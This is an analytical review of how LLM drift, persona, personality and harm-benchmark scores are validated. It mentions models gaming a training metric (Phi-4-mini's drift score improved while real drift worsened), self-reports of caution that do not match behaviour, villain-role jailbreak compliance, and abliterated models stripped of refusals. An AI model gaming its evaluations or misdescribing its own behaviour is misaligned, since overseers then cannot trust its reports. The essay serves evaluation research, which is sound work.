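By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the effects on the last two models are small to medium. Transgender status and disability were usually among the categories with the most drift, while age and education tended to rank lower.

It's less clear that the personal content caused the drift. Drift increased with prompt length across the three conditions, so part of the rise could come from having more text before the question. Testing a one-sentence prefix about something other than the user, such as the weather, or a life event told in five words would have separated the two explanations.

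The positive control also has a weakness. It is based on research into how bereavement or illness changes people's values, which doesn't establish that mentioning such an event should change a model's reasoning about an unrelated question. An instruction to reason only about legal risk, for example, would have had a more predictable effect.

### One labeler behind both scores

DTW and SRI rank the conditions almost identically for Qwen3-4B, with a rank correlation of 0.937, as they do for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *DRIFTLENS* presents this agreement as convergent validity, but two scores this similar would be expected to agree whether or not the categories capture the reasoning. Both are computed from the same labeler's category sequences, so a labeling error affects both. Half of SRI is an edit distance that equals DTW in three of the four rows of the table above.

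The paper's examples give some reason to doubt the categories. In the hair question, the step that the labeler moved to social equity is advice to focus on "personal style and confidence", which has little to do with equity. Another user asks whether it was wrong to ask a neighbor if her African children were adopted. Both with and without the irrelevant fact that the user is attractive, the reasoning includes the point that the question is sensitive and possibly intrusive. The labeler still changed all three categories, which gave the maximum drift of 1. The final answer changed from "yes" to "not necessarily", but the scores cover only the steps.

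Labeling errors may be rare. One researcher checked 100 labels and agreed with 95, and the labeler matched 91% of its own labels when it categorized the same answers twice at temperature 1. But at that rate, if errors are independent, relabeling an unchanged three-step answer would change at least one category about 24% of the time. This error also contributes to the noise floor, so it can't by itself explain the higher scores for user attributes. Different labelers agreed less often, though the reported figures conflict: the main text gives an average agreement of over 83%, while the appendix lists 75% to 80% for the three pairs.

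A later part of the same study provides a better test of convergence. The researchers trained three small models to drift less, and human annotators, rather than the labeler, judged whether the added fact had influenced the reasoning. In five of six combinations of model and training method, the annotators found less influence after training, in line with the lower drift scores. The exception was Phi-4-mini, which the researchers had trained with DTW as part of its reward. Its DTW fell from 0.249 to 0.215 or 0.229, depending on the variant, but the share of answers that annotators judged unaffected also fell, by 15 points, so training on the score apparently improved the score while worsening the drift it was supposed to measure.

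Formatting may also affect the scores. Rewarding Qwen3-4B for low DTW alone reduced its DTW only from 0.242 to 0.239. Adding a reward for following the requested answer format reduced it to 0.229. The differences are small and come without error margins, but they suggest that a model can lower its drift score partly by formatting its steps more consistently.

### Persona after a long coding session

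*ContextEcho* tests whether a model keeps its persona as a helpful assistant during long programming sessions. The researchers collected 57 real sessions from volunteers. They copy a session at a chosen point, ask the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and discard the copy so the question can't influence the rest of the session. For comparison, they ask the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure.

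A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rates each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift score is the average rating after filler minus the average rating after the real session. On five questions about coding, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored −0.05, which is essentially no drift.

In a larger experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the drift score was 0.68 when long sessions were compared with an empty conversation but 0.20 when they were compared with filler. This suggests that much of the apparent drift comes from having any long text before the question. Researchers who compared long sessions only with fresh chats would have attributed all of it to the session.

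Another control used factual questions, such as 7 times 8 or the capital of France. The drift score was zero for 21 of 22 models, and missing answers explain the exception. But answers this short leave almost no room for a persona to show, so this control could not reveal whether the judge mistakes ordinary differences in style for drift. A question that allows some variation in style without inviting self-description, such as how a bicycle stays upright, would be a harder test of the judge.

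### Whether the judge is reading style

The researchers support the judge's ratings with a fingerprint, a set of text features that a simple program computes for each answer. The program measures length and counts line breaks, em dashes, hedging phrases ("as an AI", "I don't have") and expressive phrases ("I love", "my favorite"). It also checks whether the answer names something specific, such as Python or Beethoven, without hedging. The combination of features that varies most between answers accounts for 35% of the variance in the features, and answers that score high on it tend to be those the judge rates as drifted.

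The judge's instructions make this agreement almost inevitable. They define 0 as a committed first-person claim with no hedge and 3 as a fully hedged answer, so the program counts the same phrases that the judge is instructed to score. The agreement still shows that the judge responds to real differences in the text, but not that anything changed beyond the way the model talks about itself. For example, a model that writes "I don't have preferences, but Python suits most projects" and one that writes "Python, easily" may give the same recommendation for the same reasons.

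*ContextEcho* defines persona drift as a change in the observable style of answers and makes no claim about a hidden identity. Under that definition, the fingerprint is a reasonable second measurement. If "persona" also includes values or willingness to help, evidence of drift needs to come from a method that doesn't depend on hedging.

Other work shows that judges can mistake style for substance. In *APM* (2026), which tests how well models adapt to individual users, judges gave higher personalization scores to answers that merely imitated the wording of personalized ones. The judges also scored a large model 16% to 30% higher than a small one, although neither had any information about the user. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) found that persona ratings changed with the choice of judge, the judge's temperature, and whether the scale had five or seven points.

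Drift scores in *ContextEcho* also depend on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, five judges gave the same model average scores from −0.12 to 0.17, so they disagreed on whether it had drifted at all. But they agreed that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The ranking of models is therefore better supported than the size of any one score.

Agreement between judges doesn't remove sampling error, because the judges grade the same answers. In a small check with one answer to each of five questions per condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 both gave DeepSeek V3 a drift score of −1.00, meaning that it had become much more assistant-like. When the researchers collected 25 answers per question, the scores were 0.44 and 0.54. The few answers in the first check were unrepresentative, so both judges got the score wrong. The provider had also returned some empty answers in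 that check, and the repeat used a different provider.

### Obedience to a format instruction

*ContextEcho* also includes a separate test that needs no judge. The researchers tell the model to output a single terminal command, with no introduction or formatting, and a program checks whether it obeyed. They also compare the length of the answers after a real session and after filler.

The table shows results for four Claude models. The persona scores and length ratios come from one session, and the figures for loss of compliance come from three sessions.

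| Model | Persona drift score | Loss of compliance (points) | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 52.9 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 20.3 | 6.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 37.9 | 7.5 |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 17.5 | 7.9 |

Changes in format obedience matter to users regardless of persona, because a program that expects only a command may fail if the model adds an explanation. But the format results only partly match the persona scores. Opus 4.1 showed no persona drift, yet it followed the format less often and wrote almost eight times as much. Models from other companies mostly kept to the format, even those with substantial persona drift, though several wrote much longer answers.

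Across the four Claude models, answers grew longer most where the persona score moved least. This is modest evidence against the simplest version of the style objection, that the judge just penalizes long answers. But four models is a very small sample, and the lengths come from the command task, not from the answers the judge rated.

The effect on format also depends on how the instruction is worded. When asked for a bare command, Sonnet 4.6 gave answers about 14 times longer at one late point in the session. Its answers did not change in length when it was asked for a single word or an exact piece of data, so a test of only these strict formats would have missed the problem.

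The researchers' attempt to reverse the drift gives better evidence that persona and format are separate traits. They inserted a short reminder that the model is an AI without aesthetic preferences, followed by an example of a correctly formatted command. This raised Sonnet 5's persona rating from 1.54 to 2.91, while a similarly structured placebo exchange about converting units raised it only to 2.00. On four other strict formats, though, the placebo worked about as well as the reminder. Compliance was 82.1% with neither, 89.4% with the placebo and 90.2% with the reminder. The persona rating therefore responds to text about personas, whereas format compliance improves after any recent exchange in a strict format.

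The same result shows how easy it is to coach a model to get a high persona rating. The reminder tells the model to deny having preferences, and the judge gives high ratings to answers that deny them. The rating also rose to near the maximum for models that hadn't drifted.

### Readings from inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measure persona without grading the text of the answer. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. The researchers asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's answers. They did the same for the model's normal assistant behavior. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the assistant gives a direction $v$, the Assistant Axis. If $\bar{h}$ is the average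 activation during a new answer, the reading is the dot product

$$a = \bar{h}\cdot v$$

The reading is high when the activations resemble those of the ordinary assistant and low when they resemble those of the played roles. A language model did judge which answers expressed each role well enough to include, but no judge grades the conversation under test, so the axis is much less like a persona rating than the fingerprint is.

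Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Readings stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but fell during therapy-like conversations and discussions of whether AI is conscious. A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reading, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reading. The reading therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just written than on a gradual weakening of the persona. Some of the fall could also come from the topic of conversation, since activations carry information about topics as well as roles.

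The researchers first checked the axis against behavior by steering, which means changing the activations directly. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made models more likely to adopt a role fully, for example by inventing a human name and a birthplace. Pushing them toward the assistant end made models less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with instructions to play a villainous role. Without steering, such requests succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

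They also used activation capping, which stops the reading from falling below a typical value. With the best settings, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. They chose those settings after trying many on the same kinds of test, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic. A language model judged which answers were harmful, but it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

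Steering shows that the axis influences behavior, but the evidence that a low reading predicts bad behavior is weaker. The researchers had each model play a role in one turn, took the reading, and asked a harmful question in the next. The reading correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variance. The role instruction was still in the conversation during the second turn, so it could have affected the answer directly. The angel and demon roles produced similar readings, but models gave more harmful answers when playing the demon. A low reading is better evidence that a model has left its usual persona than that it has become dangerous.

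*ContextEcho* compares the axis directly with a judge by steering Qwen 3 32B's activations back toward the assistant end after a coding session. As the steering grew stronger, the internal reading recovered, but the judge's persona rating fell by 0.24. The rank correlation between the two was −0.80, though with only four steering strengths, a correlation of that size would arise by chance about a third of the time. *ContextEcho* also steered only a single layer, whereas Lu and colleagues found that capping worked only across several layers at once. The result doesn't refute the axis, but it doesn't support treating its readings and the judge's ratings as measurements of the same thing. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) found that capping left most of the differences in belief and trust between their fine-tuned models in place.

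## Personality scores in a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske built their matrix for cases where two measures of supposedly the same trait may not agree, as with the Assistant Axis and the persona judge. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used the matrix to test whether personality questionnaires written for people give meaningful scores for language models. The study measured the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and other negative emotions) and openness to experience. Each of 18 models rated its agreement with the 300 statements of the IPIP-NEO questionnaire and the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory (BFI).

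A model that answers a questionnaire once gives only one score per trait, which isn't enough to compute a correlation. The researchers therefore put every statement into 1,250 prompts, which combined 50 short self-descriptions ("My favorite holiday is Halloween"), five introductory phrases and five wordings of the answer scale. A high correlation for extraversion means that the prompts that raised a model's extraversion score on one questionnaire also raised it on the other.

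For convergent validity, scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires had to correlate at least 0.60 on average. For discriminant validity, that average had to exceed the average correlation between different traits on different questionnaires, ignoring its sign, by at least 0.40:

$$\Delta = \bar{r}_{\text{conv}} - \bar{r}_{\text{discr}} \geq 0.40$$

Seven models passed. The table covers the 12 models with training in following instructions.

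| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Difference | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 | yes |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.48 | yes |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 | yes |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.42 | yes |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.41 | yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | yes |
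| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.29 | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.28 | no |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 | no |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 | no |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.09 | no |

The six base models, which had no such training, all failed, with correlations near zero even for the same trait. (The paper's main summary gives differences of 0.39 for Llama 2-Chat 70B and 0.38 for GPT-4o mini, which would fail them both. Those figures match their correlations between different traits, so they are probably a copying error.)

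GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the second rule is useful. Its scores on the two questionnaires agreed better than those of three models that passed, and its answers were highly consistent within each questionnaire. But its scores for different traits also correlated at 0.55, so much of the agreement was not specific to any trait.

The rule is still fairly lenient. It omits Campbell and Fiske's comparison with correlations between different traits measured by the same method, and because it uses averages, a model can pass even if one of the five traits is measured poorly. In the models that passed, different traits still correlated at around 0.4, whereas the five are only weakly related in people. One possible reason is that some prompts led the models to describe themselves more favorably than other prompts did, which would raise scores on the four desirable traits together and lower neuroticism.

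The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), keeps the cautious conclusion that some models give reliable and valid scores "under specific prompting configurations". That conclusion concerns differences between prompts given to one model, but a drift score has to detect differences between models or versions, which these correlations don't measure.

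### Whether two questionnaires are two methods

Campbell and Fiske wanted the methods to be as different as possible. The IPIP-NEO and the BFI differ in length and research tradition, but both ask respondents to rate statements on a five-point scale. Serapio-García and colleagues also used the same self-descriptions and parallel wordings of the scale in both, so a wording that pushed answers upward in one questionnaire would probably do so in the other. They checked the scores against 11 other tests, including measures of aggression and creativity, but these were questionnaires too.

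Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show how much a shared answer format can matter. Personality questionnaires usually contain statements keyed in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism, and agreeing with "I keep my cool" counts against it. If $F$ is a model's average answer to the first kind, $R$ its average answer to the second kind, and $m$ the midpoint of the scale, the trait and the response bias (the tendency to answer toward one end whatever the statement) are

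$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{F-R}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b = \frac{F+R}{2} - m$$

A model that answers 4 to everything has a trait estimate of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire where agreement always counts toward the trait, it would score 4 and look neurotic. It would also score 4 on a second questionnaire of that kind, so the two scores would agree perfectly.

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Among people, $F$ and $R$ correlated between −0.69 and −0.82, as expected if people who worry also lose their cool. Among models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five models each gave the same rating to all 300 statements. The proprietary models had less bias than the open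 ones but more than the average person.

An update could therefore produce drift in every trait score without changing any trait. Suppose the answer a model habitually gives, regardless of the statement, moved from 3 to 4. On a questionnaire with no reversed statements, its score on each trait would rise by a full point. On the neuroticism scale of the IPIP-NEO, which has 33 statements keyed one way and 27 the other, its score would rise by only 0.1.

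The IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced, so this bias probably doesn't explain most of the agreement that Serapio-García and colleagues found. But balanced keying doesn't remove a bias toward flattering answers. A model with that bias would disagree with items about worrying and agree with items about staying calm, as a calm person would.

### Self-reports against rated behavior

A more demanding test compares questionnaire answers with the models' behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) does this, and also addresses the common objection that human traits may not suit language models. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about things assistants do, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. A statistical analysis grouped 100 of the items into five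 traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (refusing unclear requests), boldness and verbosity (unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers).

The questionnaire was excellent by the usual internal checks. Answers to items on the same trait were highly consistent, and models' scores hardly changed between runs, with correlations of at least 0.965.

For the behavioral measure, each model answered 20 ordinary user requests five times, giving 2,500 answers. Three judge models rated all the answers on the five traits, except that no judge rated answers from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 answers. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

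| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The self-reports therefore show little convergent validity. With only 25 models, the correlation for any single trait is imprecise, and even the 0.40 for verbosity is compatible with zero. The average is more precise, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the weak agreement either. Four of the five correlations were still between −0.18 and 0.26 after correcting for that noise and the smaller noise in the self-reports.

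People and judges agreed most on guardedness, the trait that matters most for safety. Llama 4 Maverick scored slightly below the average model on guardedness in its self-report, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about two standard deviations below average in its self-report, but people rated it slightly above average.

Contreras also used a program to count features of the answers. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12). The judges' verbosity ratings followed word count very closely (0.87), while people's did so only moderately (0.44). Validating the judges against word count would therefore have made them look accurate, although the trait concerns unrequested extras, not length. The density of formatting marks, such as headings and bullets, was almost unrelated to responsiveness, whether self-reported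 (0.09) or rated by people (0.11) or judges (0.00). A count of refusal phrases correlated in the wrong direction with people's ratings of guardedness (−0.42), and Contreras discarded it.

On responsiveness, the self-reports agreed much better with the language-model judges than with people. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove this agreement. Contreras treats the result as suggestive, since it rests on one uncorrected test (p = 0.042). If it holds up, a language model's self-reports and another model's ratings of its answers share something that human ratings lack, so their agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it looks.

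Some items in the questionnaire asked the model to rate a statement, and others asked it to choose between four responses to a situation. Even for the same intended trait, the models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The agreement between the IPIP-NEO and the BFI may therefore depend heavily on their shared format.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) also found that questionnaires agreed with one another but not with behavior. They gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then had them write reference letters, recommend neighborhoods and advise on dilemmas. The tests correlated with one another as theory predicts. But models that scored lower on sexism or racism tended to show more of it in the letters and neighborhood recommendations, so a developer who chose a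 model for its low scores could have picked a more biased one.

### When self-reports do predict behavior

Broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models about the specific behavior being tested. Before a card game that tests risk-taking, for example, a model rated the statement that it intended to flip cards carefully. A Big Five questionnaire would ask only whether it sees itself as cautious. The other tasks tested sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

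Kocielnik and colleagues ran 11 models under about 54 combinations of settings each, such as temperature and system prompt, and correlated self-report with behavior within each model. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking, or 0.40 on average. Correlations for the Big Five scores stayed near zero. For implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, so models made more stereotyped choices when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same reversal. Even so, someone who relied on the stated intention to predict behavior would be misled.

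The same-conversation result may have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. The model's answers are still in its context when it starts the task, so it can follow them as it would any other text. Kocielnik and colleagues found that just asking models to evaluate a policy tended to make them adopt it.

When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the relationship between self-reports and behavior held for honesty and implicit bias but collapsed for sycophancy. The models' behavior showed a matching pattern, repeating almost perfectly from one conversation to another for implicit bias, partly for honesty and not at all for sycophancy. No questionnaire could predict behavior that doesn't repeat. This makes sycophancy a poor candidate for monitoring by self-report, since users won't have given the model a questionnaire earlier in the same conversation.

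These correlations compare one model under different settings, while Contreras compared different models, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that a model's answer to a question about a particular task can predict its behavior in that task, but general self-descriptions are little help in judging which of two models is more guarded.

### Six traits, three methods and 360 tests

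Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) came closer to a full matrix in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. They studied language models that play users, which developers use to test assistants. They measured the same six traits in each simulated persona in three ways. The persona described itself in an 18-item questionnaire, chose between courses of action in 30 situations, and wrote 18 free answers about its behavior. A fixed key scored the choices, and a judge graded the free answers.

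One dataset contained 75 fictional characters and public figures, such as Sheldon Cooper from *The Big Bang Theory*. Zhang and colleagues described each persona in five ways to each of four models, giving 20 combinations. Each combination had 18 tests, one for each pairing of six traits with three pairs of methods, for a total of 360.

| Requirement | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Two methods agree on the trait more than chance would produce | 99% |
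| They agree more than different traits measured by different methods | 79% |
| They agree more than different traits measured by the same method | 71% |
| All three | 68% |

The results in the first row alone are almost perfect. Respectfulness and emotional volatility, which account for 120 of the 360 tests, met all three requirements in every test. The other four traits passed only about 52% of theirs. Creative imagination was the weakest. It met the second requirement in 33% of its tests and the third in 18%, and it accounts for about half of the failures on each.

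Failure means that a persona's creative imagination score depended at least as much on its other traits, or on the way of asking, as on creative imagination. The score wasn't random, because its methods nearly always agreed more than they would by chance. But if it fell after an update, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the model had become less imaginative or, say, less curious. The methods may not be wholly at fault. Creative imagination and intellectual curiosity belong to the same broad trait in the original questionnaire, so some overlap is natural, and the matrix can't separate real overlap from contamination. On two sets of personas built from ordinary chat logs, 75% and 63% of tests met all three requirements, and these two traits were again the weakest.

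The results look far better than Contreras's, with an average correlation of 0.73 between methods on the first dataset. But Zhang and colleagues compared personas, and all three methods included the persona's description in the prompt. In one of the five conditions, that description listed the traits. A model can give matching answers by following the same description three times, without having those tendencies itself. The free answers were also descriptions of behavior rather than observed behavior.

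Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee an accurate persona. When the models had only raw dialogue, their choices and free answers correlated 0.74 with their self-reports but about 0.52 with trait ratings based on votes by the public. Errors in the votes would lower the second figure, and using one model for all three methods would raise the first. Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects, and they recommend the measure only for comparing ways of describing a persona.

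### Question order, reasoning and conversation history

All of these correlations depend on a model having a reasonably steady score. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (2026) by giving models the BFI and a questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness in 250 random orders, mostly at temperature 0. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on the five-point scale.

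If an unchanged model took the test twice with the questions in different orders, its two answers to a single question would then typically differ by about 0.4 points. A BFI trait score averages the answers to about nine questions, so if the answers varied independently, the two trait scores would typically differ by only about 0.14. The difference could be larger, because question order mattered only when earlier answers stayed in the conversation, and one unusual early answer can shift many later ones in the same direction.

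An evaluator could avoid this variation by always asking the questions in the same order. At temperature 0, the scores might then repeat almost exactly, but they would describe only the model's answers in that order. An update could also shift the scores by changing the model's answer to a single early question.

Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters more variable and the four larger ones less variable. A model with its previous answers in context may stick to them, which would reduce variation within a conversation but not between conversations. Four models are too few to establish a size at which the effect reverses.

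Reasoning before answering usually increased the variation. Tosato and colleagues attribute this to models producing different justifications on different runs. They ran that comparison at temperature 0.6, so decoding randomness contributed to the variation. Rewriting the questions to suit language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", did not significantly change the variation.

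Larger models gave steadier answers overall, but their scores were also more extreme. This may explain the steadiness, since a model that gives the most favorable answer to nearly every question has little room to vary. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and that self-reports may not reflect behavior. Their warning that models may shift their stance during therapy or financial advice therefore goes beyond their data, which contain no advice.

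Steady scores don't establish steady behavior either. A model usually answers a questionnaire item with one number, drawn from its probabilities after a prompt about itself. Whether it refuses a dangerous request depends on its probabilities after that request. Training can change one set of probabilities and leave the other almost unchanged, so an update could make a model far more willing to help with dangerous requests while it still rates itself 5 out of 5 for caution.

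Contreras's repeatable but uninformative self-reports fit this account. Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that detailed persona prompts made self-reports more consistent across conversations, but did not make behavior match them, fits it too. A developer who relied on a questionnaire to check whether such a prompt had stabilized a model would conclude that it had, even though the model's behavior might still not match its answers.

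## Harm benchmarks in a multitrait-multimethod matrix

To test whether a model will help with dangerous requests, developers usually send it some and have another model grade the answers. This measures what the model writes rather than how it describes itself, but the result could also depend on the benchmark's prompts or its scorer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the prompts from the scorers in five popular benchmarks to measure the effect of each. All five benchmarks draw their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI companies, so they appear to measure the same thing.

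A scorer is a judge together with its instructions, scale and threshold. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, at temperature 0.6, and all five scorers graded each answer. The five prompt sets and five scorers form 25 combinations, five of which are the benchmarks as released. Four models were standard chat models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Six were popular fine-tuned versions, some specialized in finance or medicine. The other three were abliterated, meaning altered so that they no longer refuse.

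| Scorer | Judge | What counts as unsafe | Average on its own prompts | Average on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Raises an ethical concern | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | Scores 4 or 5 out of 5 for violating policy | 2.5 out of 5 | 0.29 |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Contains specific harmful details | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | Does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | 0.21 | 0.45 |
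| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Gives some level of answer | 0.97 | 0.97 |

When each scorer grades answers to its own benchmark's prompts, HarmEval's looks almost three times as harsh as StrongREJECT's. When both grade the same answers (last column), StrongREJECT's is harsher. Comparing the benchmarks only as released would therefore put the two scorers in the wrong order for those answers.

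The ForbiddenQuestions scorer labeled 97% of answers unsafe, and its rate was also close to the maximum on the other prompt sets. It would do very well on a null test, since an unchanged model would score about 0.97 both times, but so would a model that had become much more dangerous. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore left this scorer out of analyses that need to tell models apart.

### Scorers against prompts

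For each model, Khan and Hadfield-Menell kept the prompts fixed, swapped the scorers and took the standard deviation of the resulting unsafe rates. They then kept the scorer fixed and swapped the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 when they swapped scorers and 0.099 when they swapped prompts.

They call this comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive", and their caution is justified. Swapping scorers had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models. If each effect were equally likely to be the larger one, swapping scorers would have the larger effect for 8 or more models 29% of the time. Their own test, which also accounts for the size of each gap, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05, so the result depends on the models with large gaps, mainly the abliterated and specialized ones.

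The figures must also exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, or they would be much larger. The first four averages in the table's last column have a standard deviation of about 0.12, and adding the fifth raises it to 0.29. How much scorers matter therefore depends heavily on which ones a study includes.

| Benchmark | Spread of its scorer across prompt sets | Spread of its prompts across scorers |
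|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.056 | 0.108 |
| HEx-PHI | 0.090 | 0.142 |
| HarmEval | 0.139 | 0.197 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.142 | 0.107 |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the steadiness of JailbreakBench's scorer to its strict threshold. But this scorer also labels few answers unsafe, so its rate has little room to vary. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, whose rate is near the other end of the scale, would look steady for the same reason. Khan and Hadfield-Menell are more convincing about the prompts. HarmEval's prompts were selected with an older toxicity filter, which favors offensive wording over requests with a clear right response, and scorers disagreed most about the answers to those prompts.

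A scorer that added 20 points to every model's unsafe rate would change the scores without changing how the models compare. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest) in each combination. Gemma always ranked between 11 and 13, and two of the abliterated models always ranked between 1 and 4. Ranks in the middle of the table varied much more. WiroAI-Finance spanned nine rank positions across the combinations, and two other specialized models, Meditron3 and Llama-Finance-8B, each spanned six.

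Some of this movement could be sampling error, since models in the middle of the ranking have similar unsafe rates and answered each prompt only once. If two models had true rates of 20% and 25% and each answered 100 prompts, the safer one would look worse about one time in five. Having the models answer the same prompts again, with the same scorer, would have shown how much the ranks move from sampling alone.

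### Harm categories as traits

Khan and Hadfield-Menell then built a matrix with harm categories as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. For each category, they computed two average rank correlations across the 13 models. The convergent correlation is between different benchmarks on the same category, such as fraud in HEx-PHI and fraud in StrongREJECT. The discriminant correlation is between different categories in the same benchmark, such as fraud and malware in HEx-PHI. A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher.

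| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
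| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

Four of the ten categories pass, all narrowly. Fraud passes by the largest margin, and financial advice fails by the same margin. The first seven rows are close to ties.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that benchmarks agree on harms such as fraud and malware because these are concrete. The convergent correlations do show agreement, but the discriminant correlations are just as high, since two benchmarks agree about fraud roughly as well as one benchmark's fraud ranking agrees with its malware ranking. This is good evidence that the benchmarks agree on which models are unsafe overall, but very little evidence that a fraud score measures anything specific to fraud. If a model's fraud score rose after an update, an evaluator couldn't conclude that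 the change was specific to fraud.

### What 13 models can settle

A correlation of 0.84 across 13 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Averaging over pairs of benchmarks reduces this uncertainty only slightly, because every pair uses the same models, and several of these are modified copies of the same Llama and Qwen models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents that covered up to 22 models, reports a correlation of 0.72 between two safety measures, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Differences of 0.03 or less in the table therefore barely distinguish the categories that pass from those that narrowly fail.

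The choice of models also raises the correlations. If two abliterated models always ranked least safe and Gemma always ranked safest, the rank correlations would average 0.54 even if the order of the other ten models were random in every category and benchmark. A study limited to ordinary chat models might find much weaker agreement with the same benchmarks.

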